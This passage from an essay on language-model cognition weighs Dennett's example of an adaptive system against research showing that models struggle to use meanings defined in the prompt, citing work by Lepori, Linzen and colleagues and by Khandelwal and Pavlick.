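This is a fair criticism of the original conclusion, but Dennett's example only partly supports the alternative. His richer system detects changes in its environment and responds appropriately. Llama 2 didn't adapt itself, because the researchers trained it on thousands of labelled puzzles. People can usually work out a new kind of puzzle from a few examples.

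In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that kind of adaptation. They defined new meanings in the prompt and tested whether models could use them, both to predict the next token and in a new task called adaptive world modelling. Openly available models struggled on both, even when their activations encoded the new meanings. The best proprietary reasoning models were also unreliable at using new patterns from the prompt in adaptive world modelling.

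That is a more serious problem for the defence of language models than low scores on unfamiliar puzzles, because a model that encodes the new meanings has already handled the input format. It also fits Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiments, where Llama 3 often represented the intermediate answer but still got the final one wrong.
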